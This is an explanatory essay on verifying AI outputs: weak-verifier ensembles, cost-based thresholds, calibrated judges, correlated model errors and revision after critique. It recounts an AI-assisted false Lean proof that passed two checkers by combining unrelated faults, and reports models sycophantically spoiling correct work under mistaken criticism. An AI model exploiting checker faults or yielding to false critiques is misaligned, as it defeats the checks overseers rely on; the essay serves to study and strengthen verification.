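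*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to language models in a system called Weaver. Weaver converts each model's scores into pass or fail votes, drops the least useful models, and fits error rates to the agreement between every pair. It needs correct answers for only about 1% of the questions, and uses them to estimate the base rate.

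In Weaver's main test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. Weaver used 33 models to check the answers, then chose the answer most likely to be correct.

| Method of choosing an answer | GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 47.4% | 72.2% |
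| Plain average of ten highly ranked scoring models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| A correct answer whenever there is one | 81.0% | 91.9% |

On the science questions, averaging ten scoring models was slightly worse than taking the first answer. Weaver's lead in this table comes from using more models as well as from its weights. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave both methods the same models, Weaver beat plain averaging by 2.4 to 10.1 percentage points.

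Like Kwok and colleagues' results, these results measure ranking and don't show whether the estimated probabilities are accurate enough to accept or reject a single output. The method also treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, so it overrates checks that miss the same errors.

### Accept, revise or reject according to cost

Turning a probability into a decision requires weighing how serious each possible mistake would be. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow showed that the best rule for a recognition system that may decline to classify difficult cases is to decline whenever the probability of the most likely answer falls below a threshold. Engineers call this the reject option, but in a verification pipeline it corresponds to revision or referral, since the output isn't thrown away.

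Let *p* be the probability that the output is correct. Accepting a wrong output loses *L*, discarding a correct one loses *K*, and revising the output or referring it to a person costs *R*. Assume for now that revision or referral always settles the case correctly. The expected losses are (1 − *p*)*L* for accepting, *pK* for rejecting and *R* for revising. Accepting is at least as good as revising when (1 − *p*)*L* ≤ *R*, and rejecting is at least as good when *pK* ≤ *R*. So the pipeline should:

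- accept when *p* is at least 1 − *R*/*L*
- reject when *p* is at most *R*/*K*
- revise when *p* is between the two.

If *L* is 20, *K* is 2 and *R* is 1, the pipeline accepts at 0.95 or above and rejects at 0.5 or below.

| Verdicts | *p* | Loss if accepted | Loss if revised | Loss if rejected | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 0.955 | 0.89 | 1 | 1.91 | Accept |
| Only A passes | 0.504 | 9.91 | 1 | 1.01 | Revise |
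| Only B passes | 0.220 | 15.61 | 1 | 0.44 | Reject |
| Neither passes | 0.013 | 19.74 | 1 | 0.03 | Reject |

Two of these decisions are close. If Check B passed 35% of wrong outputs instead of 30%, the probability after two passes would be 0.948, and the pipeline should revise those outputs. When the estimate is this close to the threshold, the pipeline needs precise error rates or a safety margin. In the harder batch, where *p* is only 0.78 after two passes, the pipeline shouldn't accept anything without revision or referral.

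The same figures show how much a check is worth. With no checks, the best policy for the first batch is to revise or refer everything, which loses 1,000 units per 1,000 outputs. With Check A, the pipeline can reject the outputs that fail and revise the rest, which loses 710. Adding Check B cuts the loss to 653. Check B therefore saves 57 units across the 650 outputs that pass A, so it is worth running only if each run adds less than about 0.09 units of loss.

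These thresholds change if revision can fail. If a fraction *f* of revised outputs are wrong and go into use anyway, the true cost of revision is *R* + *fL*. When *f* is 2%, the cost rises from 1 to 1.4, and the thresholds become 0.93 and 0.70. The pipeline should now reject outputs that pass only A.

Revision isn't worthwhile for any output once the true cost of revising reaches *KL*/(*K* + *L*), or about 1.82 here. That happens when just over 4% of revised outputs go out wrong. Without a useful revision step, the pipeline should accept outputs whose *p* is at least *L*/(*L* + *K*), or 0.91, and reject the rest. Running the checks again on revised outputs can reduce *f*, but it adds to the cost of revision. The chance of failure may also differ between correct and wrong outputs, in which case the cost of revision depends on *p*.

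### Which stage to run first

If every check must pass, the pipeline can stop at the first failure, so the order affects the cost but not the decision. Suppose A costs 1 and B costs 10, in a unit much smaller than the one for losses. Running A first costs 1 for every output plus 10 for each of the 65% that pass, an average of 7.5 per output. Running B first costs 10 for every output plus 1 for each of the 66% that pass, an average of 10.66.

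The general rule is to start with the check that has the lowest cost per rejection. A rejects 35% of outputs at a cost of 1 each, so its cost per rejection is 1/0.35, or about 2.9. B's is about 29. With more than two checks, the rule uses each check's rejection rate among outputs that passed the earlier stages. Those outputs are more often correct, so later checks reject a smaller share of them than of the whole batch.

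Running A first is also cheaper under the three-way rule. After A fails an output, the probability that the output is correct is 0.086. Neither verdict from B could raise this above 0.5, so the pipeline can reject the output without running B. If B runs first, A's verdict can always change the decision, so every output needs both checks, at a cost of 11.

BioCypher also places checks that need little compute early. If the model got stuck in a loop, or if an optional check finds that it refused to answer, the pipeline skips the more compute-intensive steps of filling in the form. But if checking stops at the first failure, a reviser may fix that failure and then run into a second. The designers also can't tell whether two checks make the same mistakes unless they sometimes run both, so it makes sense to run every check on a random sample of outputs.

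A check that takes little compute can also settle the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to a better judge. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) tests this arrangement on British financial rules. A keyword program gave each text a score, and a model judged only the texts that scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Accuracy was 94% on one rule, compared with 96% when the model judged everything. On a harder rule it was 67%, compared with 74%. The test was small, so chance could explain both gaps, but the model can't correct the keyword program's mistakes on texts that score outside that range.

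### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed a general method for deciding when to stop testing, to reduce the number of items that inspectors had to test. His sequential test multiplies the likelihood ratios as the verdicts arrive. If users will tolerate a false acceptance rate of α and a false rejection rate of β, the test accepts when the product reaches about (1 − β)/α and rejects when it falls to about β/(1 − α). Between those limits, it runs another check.

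With both error rates at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Suppose the pipeline can run several independent checks, each as good as A. Two passes give 4.75 × 4.75, or 22.6, so the test accepts. One failure gives 1/16, just above the lower limit, and a second failure leads to rejection. A pass and a failure give 0.30, so the test continues. For independent checks of equal quality, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer checks on average. POPPER's running product of e-values has only an upper limit because it controls only false acceptances.

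Wald's test assumes that another independent check is always available. A pipeline soon runs out of independent checks, and asking the same judge again usually adds little because it tends to repeat its errors. If the evidence is still between the limits for accepting and rejecting after the last check, the output has to go to revision or to a person.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

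The rules so far assume the error rates are known. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets a confidence threshold directly from human-labelled examples and allows for the uncertainty in a small sample. Its judges are models that choose the better of two answers, and each choice has a confidence score. The system accepts a choice only if its score reaches the threshold. Otherwise it escalates the case to a stronger model, and if no model's score is high enough, it leaves the case undecided.

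To find the threshold, the system starts with a very strict one, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagreed with people on the labelled cases above it. It then calculates the highest true rate of disagreement compatible with this count. If that rate is within the user's limit, the system tries a lower threshold, and it stops at the first one that fails.

Suppose a user will tolerate 10% disagreement, and the judge disagreed with people on 15 of the 200 cases above some threshold. The observed rate is 7.5%, but a judge with a true rate of 10% would disagree on 15 or fewer cases about 14% of the time, so the threshold fails if the user wants 90% confidence.

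The system guarantees, with a chosen confidence such as 90%, that the judge will agree with people on at least a chosen share of the cases it decides. When several judges work in sequence, the system calibrates each one on the cases that the earlier ones declined, and divides the permitted 10% chance of failure among the judges.

Jung and colleagues tested this on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with people 78% of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 85% agreement, a sequence of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decided 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 decided fewer than a fifth of those cases. When they used GPT-4 with a threshold set from the observed agreement rate, with no allowance for chance, it met the target in only 54% of splits.

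The confidence score in that test came from asking each model five times, with different examples of human preferences each time. This cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. Asking each model only once cost 66% as much as using GPT-4 and still produced a decision in 61% of cases.

The undecided cases were also harder for people. On average, 81.5% of annotators took the majority view on them, compared with 90.2% on the cases the system decided. Escalating an undecided case to one person may therefore produce a verdict that another person would reverse.

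Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) retested the same method with other models in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, using four datasets and two sequences of judges, and got less encouraging results. The method was guaranteed to succeed in 90% of runs, but it did so for only two of the eight combinations of dataset and judge sequence, and its lowest success rate was 37%. They attribute the shortfall to confidence scores that don't rise consistently with human agreement. Their own trained confidence score improved all eight results, but still only two reached 90%.

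That explanation may be incomplete. If the system fixes its list of thresholds in advance, it can choose an unreliable threshold only by wrongly approving the first unreliable one on the list, which happens at most 10% of the time. This holds even if confidence is a poor guide to agreement, although the system may then stop early and decide few cases. Some of the failures probably come from chance variation in the test cases, because Jin and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the observed agreement reached the target.

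The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same source as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues calibrated their system on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others, and it still met its targets in more than 90% of splits. But *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent work in which related guarantees failed after the data changed, unless someone verified them again. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends monitoring for such changes and recalculating the thresholds, which takes little compute because it needs no training. A new generator is an obvious reason to recalculate, since its mistakes may be harder to spot.

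The original method covers choices between two answers, and *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends it to larger sets. Both guarantees use human judgement as the standard, so they don't protect against errors that people would also make.

### Two published decision tables

Many pipelines write their rule as a table instead of using probabilities. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one in *AVCORP* to build a collection of dialogues from Avalon, a game in which some players secretly work against the rest. Two models each wrote a version of a dialogue, and a judge model marked both versions pass or fail on five criteria, such as whether the dialogue fits the record of the game.

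| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Both versions pass all five criteria | Compare them and select the better one |
| One version passes all five | Select it |
| Neither passes all five, but at least one passes four | Correct the failed criterion in the better version |
| Both pass three or fewer | Generate a new dialogue |
| A corrected or new dialogue still fails after three rechecks | Flag it for a person |

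Of the 975 dialogues, the judge selected 910 unchanged, corrected 61 and replaced 4. Under the table's rules, an output must pass every check, and the number of failures only determines whether to correct it or start again. That number is a reasonable guide to how much work a repair needs, although a single fault can make an output impossible to repair.

The recheck is weaker than the first check because its instructions tell the judge to accept by default and to fail a criterion only if the violation is beyond debate. A dialogue corrected for a known fault therefore faces a lower standard than one that was never revised. A pipeline that releases outputs should make the recheck at least as strict as the first check.

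*ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes machine learning research ideas and compares them with recent papers and with lessons from rejected conference submissions.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The idea clearly repeats a known reason for rejection | Abandon |
| It combines two approaches that often fail together, and no available change would fix this | Abandon |
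| A recent paper already uses exactly the same mechanism | Abandon |
| It names a known research tactic but doesn't carry it out | Revise |
| There are only borderline concerns | Revise if they affect an essential part, otherwise advance |

A model makes these findings and can misread a paper, but it can't override the first three rows by deciding that an idea's strengths outweigh a fatal fault. In one run, the system proposed to prove performance guarantees for an algorithm called Sticky Track-and-Stop. It abandoned the idea after finding a 2025 paper that had already proved them. The idea had passed two of the four checks, so averaging the results would have given it a middling score.

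### Why hard requirements should not be averaged with soft scores

An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. This is reasonable for qualities that users would trade against each other, such as brevity and detail, but not for requirements that the output must meet. For example, tidy code and clear comments don't make a calendar patch usable if it returns the wrong date.

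The weights explain why a veto is right in such cases. A failed check multiplies the odds that an output is correct by *r*/(1 − *a*). If a check never fails a correct output, *r* is zero, so a failure reduces the odds to zero regardless of the other checks. A valid, reproducible counterexample is a failure of this kind, because a correct program has no counterexamples. Averaging can't reproduce this effect, because one bad score can lower an average by only a limited amount.

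Zhao and colleagues apply the same reasoning when they score an idea's novelty from 1 to 5. They compare the idea with each of the most similar earlier papers and keep the lowest score. If one paper already contains the whole idea (a score of 1) and nine are unrelated (5 each), the average is 4.6 even though the idea isn't new.

If the worst result decides, one mistaken comparison is enough to reject a new idea. With ten comparisons, each with an independent 2% chance of a false match, about 18% of new ideas would fail. A vague output can also score well on a single measure. In one evaluation, ideas from GPT-5.5 had the highest average novelty and the lowest quality, because they were too vague to match any earlier paper. Reporting the two scores separately is more informative than averaging them.

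BioCypher likewise keeps its rubric scores separate from the pass or fail result. High scores can't change a fail to a pass, but the pipeline can fail an answer if the judge doesn't find text to support a score.

A veto is only as reliable as the check behind it, so a judge's unproven objection should count as evidence with its own error rate, even when the requirement is absolute.

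## When checks share the same errors

The arithmetic for Checks A and B assumed that they err independently. Suppose instead that their error rates stay the same, but B passes 80% of the wrong outputs that A passed, perhaps because both checks are models that miss the same plausible mistakes. B now passes 64 of those 80 outputs. Its false acceptance rate is still 30%, or 120 of the 400 wrong outputs, so it also passes 56 of the 320 that A rejected. The results for correct outputs don't change.

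| Verdicts | Correct outputs | Wrong, if independent | Wrong, if errors overlap | Share correct, if independent | Share correct, if errors overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 513 | 24 | 64 | 95.5% | 88.9% |
| Only A passes | 57 | 56 | 16 | 50.4% | 78.1% |
| Only B passes | 27 | 96 | 56 | 22.0% | 32.5% |
| Neither passes | 3 | 224 | 264 | 1.3% | 1.1% |

Once an output has passed A, passing B multiplies the odds that it is correct by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, compared with 3 when the checks erred independently. Outputs that pass both checks therefore no longer reach the 0.95 threshold for acceptance, so the pipeline has to revise them or refer them to a person. It also revises outputs that pass only A and rejects the rest, so B's result never changes a decision. Adding B no longer reduces the loss, which it lowered by 57 units per 1,000 outputs when the errors were independent.

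Testing each check separately wouldn't reveal this, because their error rates are the same in both cases. Estimating error rates from agreement, as Dawid and Skene did, is worse because it also gets the individual rates wrong. In the earlier example with Check C, the overlap between A and B would mean the estimate would be that A passes 12% of wrong outputs, when the true figure is 20%. A direct way to measure the overlap is to run both checks on outputs whose correctness is known and count the wrong ones that pass both.

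### The original test of independence

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the result. The case for it depended on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately from one specification, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on the same million random inputs and checked the results against a trusted reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these. If the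 versions had failed independently, only about 126 inputs would have caused more than one to fail.

Some of these failures came from the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. Others came from different mistakes. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many of the faults seemed unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the program, yet the same inputs triggered them. Two reviewers can therefore miss the same wrong output for unrelated reasons.

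Voting still helped a great deal. According to the reply, single versions failed on an average of about 700 inputs in a million, and votes of three versions failed on an average of about 40. Based on the versions' published failure rates, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million if the versions had failed independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Several agent systems made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

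Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one program accounted for more than half of the failures, and a single bad program is easy to outvote. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

### Models that are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. But a checker that solves a question itself and compares answers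 will pass a wrong answer whenever it chooses the same option.

Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder to choose checkers for a pipeline, because designers want the most accurate models in that role.

The pattern may not hold for every task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs from 12 models and found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. This study counted failures on the same tests, whereas the other counted identical wrong answers. Even so, the failures overlapped so much that a vote of five programs raised reliability only from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

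Model judges also share errors. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. The average judge accepted about half of them. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by at least six judges, but a third were.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

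*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could raise it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

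The correct answer in this test was the one most of 100 people chose, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings. But on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel of models still had only 2.7 effective votes. Kohli estimates that human panels have about twice as many effective votes as the models. That comparison favours people, because they can hardly all be wrong when their majority defines the right answer.

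Correlations between pairs of checks can also understate the risk. Suppose wrong outputs come in four equally common types. One check passes types 1 and 2, a second passes types 1 and 3, and a third passes types 1 and 4. Each check passes half the wrong outputs, and any two of them both pass a quarter, as if they were independent. But all three pass type 1, so a quarter of wrong outputs get through, rather than the eighth that would get through if all three checks were independent.

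In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of MATH-500 problems, while calculations from their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1% to 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the excess over the prediction is uncertain. But developers of a pipeline that requires every check to pass should count the wrong outputs that pass all of them, rather than estimate that number from pairs of checks.

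Counting shared errors requires known answers, but contradictions can reveal some of them without any. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) has two models each judge a statement and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. Contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. The method misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because neither model contradicts itself.

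### When more judging lowers precision

Asking a judge about an output several times and taking the majority verdict amplifies whichever verdict the judge usually gives. Iyengar shows that this lowers precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, if the majority vote multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones.

Check B alone passes 540 of the 600 correct outputs and 120 of the 400 wrong ones in a single call. Suppose each correct output has a 90% chance of passing any given call. Many combinations of chances would give the wrong outputs their 30% average. Each wrong output might have a 30% chance of passing any given call, or 150 convincing ones might each have an 80% chance while the other 250 never pass.

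| Method | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 540 | 120 | 81.8% |
| Majority of three, all wrong outputs equally convincing | 583 | 86 | 87.1% |
| Majority of three, 150 convincing wrong outputs | 583 | 134 | 81.3% |

In the last row, voting raises correct acceptances by 8% and false acceptances by 12%, so precision falls. With very many calls, the judge would accept all 600 correct outputs and all 150 convincing wrong ones, for a precision of 80%.

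Iyengar tested the condition by drawing one of the eight judges at random for each call. On MATH-500, going from one call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052. The acceptance of correct answers rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of only 1.026, so the judges met the condition. Precision, calculated for each problem and then averaged, stayed at about 72%, so the harm was slight and the main drawback was having to make eight extra calls.

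The judges did not meet the condition on GPQA, the set of hard science questions. The vote cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised correct acceptances by 7%, and average precision rose from 56.9% to 63.8%. A designer can find out which case applies by running several judge calls on each output in a labelled sample and counting the wrong outputs that pass more than half of their calls.

### One false proof, two faulty checkers

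Proof checkers are far more reliable than judges, but running two of them doesn't guarantee a correct result either. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean's kernel accepted it, but it was invalid. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported the bug. Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour.

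skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' own account of what happened. When the kernel processed certain complicated data types, it dropped some arguments without checking them. Nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust, did check those arguments. But a week-old version of nanoda accepted the disproof as well, because of an unrelated fault. It didn't verify the name of a type when a proof extracted a field from a data structure. The disproof placed an expression that nanoda misjudged exactly where the kernel never looked. Nanoda's fault had a fix before anyone reported the kernel bug, so users with the current version had protection.

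Multiplying error rates is misleading in a case like this. An ordinary mistake in a proof would almost never trigger two unrelated faults, but somebody searching for a false proof that passes can combine them on purpose. Ordinary users were at little risk because only code that bypassed Lean's usual input checks could reach the kernel bug. But an attacker could exploit it even when the user ran comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's fault. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

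More faults soon emerged, some found by OpenAI's internal models. *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, describes how nanoda handled several of them.

| Fault in the official kernel | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|
| It misjudged whether some expressions were propositions | Nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| Whether it treated two expressions as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | Nanoda caught both false proofs |
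| A counter could overflow and corrupt memory | Nanoda was unaffected, because it doesn't use Lean's runtime |

Another checker, lean4lean, shared the July fault because its code for those data types is a port of the kernel's. The developers believe it did not share the fault in the first row of the table. A second program therefore adds the most protection where its author solved the problem independently.

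Lean's developers responded partly by encouraging more checkers. Breitner counts 36 in a collection called the Lean Kernel Arena. The developers also simplified Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write. Each new checker makes it harder to construct a false proof that passes them all, but any checker may have its own bugs.

The stronger remedy is a formally verified checker such as con-leche, whose proof rules out mistakes of this type in the checker's own code. Breitner's first attempt, begun on 30 July, was a version of nanoda that justified every step in set theory as it ran. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. Con-leche doesn't need to justify each step this way because its proof is about the checker itself. That proof doesn't cover Lean's runtime, where the memory fault occurred, so it still makes sense to run unrelated checkers alongside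 con-leche, as the community did for the Riemann hypothesis.

### What makes errors overlap less

Many designers use a model from another family for the second check. Gorbett and colleagues measured the effect with 15 models from five families. They read each model's verdict with probes, which are simple classifiers applied to its internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

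A formula shows why the benefit is small. If two checks have false acceptance rates *a*₁ and *a*₂, and their errors on wrong outputs have correlation ρ, then

share of wrong outputs that both pass = *a*₁*a*₂ + ρ√(*a*₁(1 − *a*₁)*a*₂(1 − *a*₂))

For Checks A and B this is 0.06 + 0.183ρ, and the 64 shared errors correspond to a correlation of about 0.55. Lowering the correlation by 0.10, as in the better of Gorbett and colleagues' results, would reduce those 64 errors to 57. Halving B's false acceptance rate to 15% while the correlation stayed at 0.55 would instead reduce them to 43. A more accurate check from the same family can therefore be better than a less accurate one from another family.

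Kohli also found little benefit from mixing model families. Errors had an average correlation of 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Rewording the prompt or changing the randomness of the models' answers made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

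Giving the second check different information should help when the first check's reasoning would mislead the second. The clearest evidence comes from Kapetanovic and colleagues, who found that a judge shown an earlier wrong label often fails to correct it. Hiding earlier verdicts prevents errors shared for that reason, but not errors that come from similar training. Agarwal's campaign and Song's experiments don't show how many errors a reviewer avoids by not seeing the author's argument.

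A different kind of evidence can settle a question that every reviewer has misjudged, as when three test cases disproved the OpenSSL flaw that more than 80 agents had endorsed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) likewise recommends using better models or grounding answers in sources rather than relying on consensus. In its test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The benchmark didn't measure how much grounding would help. Controlled comparisons of how much the errors of tests, sources and judges overlap are hard to find.

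Tests can also contain the mistake they are supposed to catch. If the model that wrote the calendar patch also writes its tests, the tests may treat 29 February 2100 as a valid date. Knight and Leveson's reply cites an experiment by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures. They suggest that people who write test data tend to make the same mistakes as the programmers. The expected dates for the calendar tests could instead come from a published table of leap years, which doesn't depend on the model.

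## What happens when a rejected output is revised

Suppose the reviewer sends the calendar patch back with the date 29 February 2100, which doesn't exist. The patch improves only if its author, whether a model or a person, acts on the objection and gets the new version right. But the reviewer may reject a correct patch, or the author may ignore a valid objection or respond to it with another faulty rule. Comparing accuracy before and after revision doesn't show which of these happened.

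### The gain from one round

The effect of one round of review and revision is

accuracy after revision = *A*(1 − φδ) + (1 − *A*)ρ*r*

Here *A* is the starting accuracy, φ is the false rejection rate, and δ is the chance that the author spoils a correct answer after a false rejection. The reviewer rejects a share ρ of the wrong answers, and the author repairs a share *r* of those rejected wrong answers. In earlier formulas, *r* stood for the false rejection rate.

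So φδ is the share of correct answers that a round spoils, and ρ*r* is the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Accuracy rises if

ρ*r* / φδ > *A* / (1 − *A*)

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, states the same condition and notes that it tightens quickly as starting accuracy rises. The repair rate must be more than three times the spoiling rate at a starting accuracy of 75%, and more than 19 times at 95%. A round that repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of correct ones would raise an accuracy of 75% to 78.8%, but lower an accuracy of 95% to 91.8%.

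Both rates depend on the set-up, including what the model is given. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and the model broke 28 of them. It broke 100 when it also received material that another model had written to help it.

### Following every rejection

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer measured every term in the formula. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed all 100 answers: Gemini itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of the problems. Each time a reviewer rejected an answer, Gemini received its own solution with the critique and revised it once.

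| Result | Self-review | Reviewer from another family | Weak reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rejected | 59 | 28 | 2 |
| Wrong answer repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answer replaced by another wrong one | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answer unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Correct answer spoiled | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy after revision | 58% | 64% | 52% |

For self-review, φ is 18/52, δ is 3/18, ρ is 41/48 and *r* is 9/41. The formula gives 0.52 × (1 − 3/52) + 0.48 × 9/48, which is 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%. For the reviewer from another family, it gives 0.52 + 0.12, or 64%.

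The six-point gain from self-review could easily be chance (*p* = 0.146), while the 12-point gain is very unlikely to be (*p* = 0.0005). The difference between the two gains could also be chance (*p* = 0.238). The two reviewers differed most clearly in which answers they rejected. Self-review rejected 17 correct answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted, and the reverse never happened.

Self-review wrongly rejected 18 correct answers but spoiled only three, because the author returned the same answer in the other 15 cases. Each time the author did change a correct answer, the new one was wrong. If it had acted on every rejection, with the same results as when it did act, it would have spoiled 18 answers and repaired 11 or 12, and accuracy would have fallen to about 46%. That estimate is rough because it relies on only three spoiled answers, but it shows that an author that follows instructions more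 readily could do worse with the same reviewer.

This was a small pilot with one author, one round of revision and models that are modest by current standards. All the problems had numeric answers and came from one band of difficulty. The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they could miss earlier mistakes. A provider's usage limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, which Tanveer counted as acceptances, so this reviewer may catch more errors than the table shows. It spoiled none of the 52 correct answers, but a true spoiling rate of 5.6% would produce that result one time in twenty.

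### Critiques that the author ignores or misreads

A good reviewer achieves little if the author doesn't use its critiques. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of organising copies of the model gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 olympiad problems. In one, a reviewer advises a solver, which can keep its answer anyway. In the other, three equal agents discuss a shared answer and submit it only when all approve.

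| Measure | Separate reviewer | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that identify a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques that lead to a changed answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Correct answers kept despite a false objection | 92% | 71% |
| First submitted answer correct | 72.8% | 78.6% |

The separate reviewer's objections were right more often, but the solver usually kept its answer. This also protected correct answers from false objections. The two designs differ in several other ways, and the discussion used about 50% more tokens, so the comparison doesn't prove that ignored critiques caused the gap.

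Yang and colleagues then tried two changes to the original design. When the solver had to acknowledge each critique in words, the share of useful critiques that led to a change fell to 17.5%, probably because the solver could write the acknowledgement and leave its answer alone. Placing the advice directly in the solver's working context raised accuracy after retries from 85.2% to 86.3%, but the solver changed its answer after only 22.7% of useful critiques, a smaller share than in the original design, so the use of critiques can't explain the gain.

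Ideally an author would act on valid critiques and resist mistaken ones. Bui (2026) tested a way to do this in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*. Before reading any feedback, the model writes down its main claims, the checks that support them and how confident it is in each. Five Gemini models each received mistaken criticism of 15 sound reports or calculations and valid criticism of five flawed ones.

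| Method | Sound work spoiled, of 75 | Flawed work fixed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 | 24 |
| Record written after reading the criticism | 34 | 24 |
| Record written before reading it | 9 | 23 |

The timing matters because a model that has already read a complaint tends to discount its earlier checks. Telling models to stand firm also reduced the damage, but only by making them reject more valid hints on a set of difficult exam questions.

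Without a record of its claims and confidence, Gemini 3.5 Flash spoiled all 15 of its sound pieces of work, while the strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, spoiled none. On code, which was checked with hidden tests, reviewers wrongly complained about requirements the models had met. The four weaker models then broke 9% to 21% of those requirements without a record, and 0% to 9% with one. Bui's mistaken reviewers usually gave a short objection with no failing case, so a detailed but false argument might do more damage.

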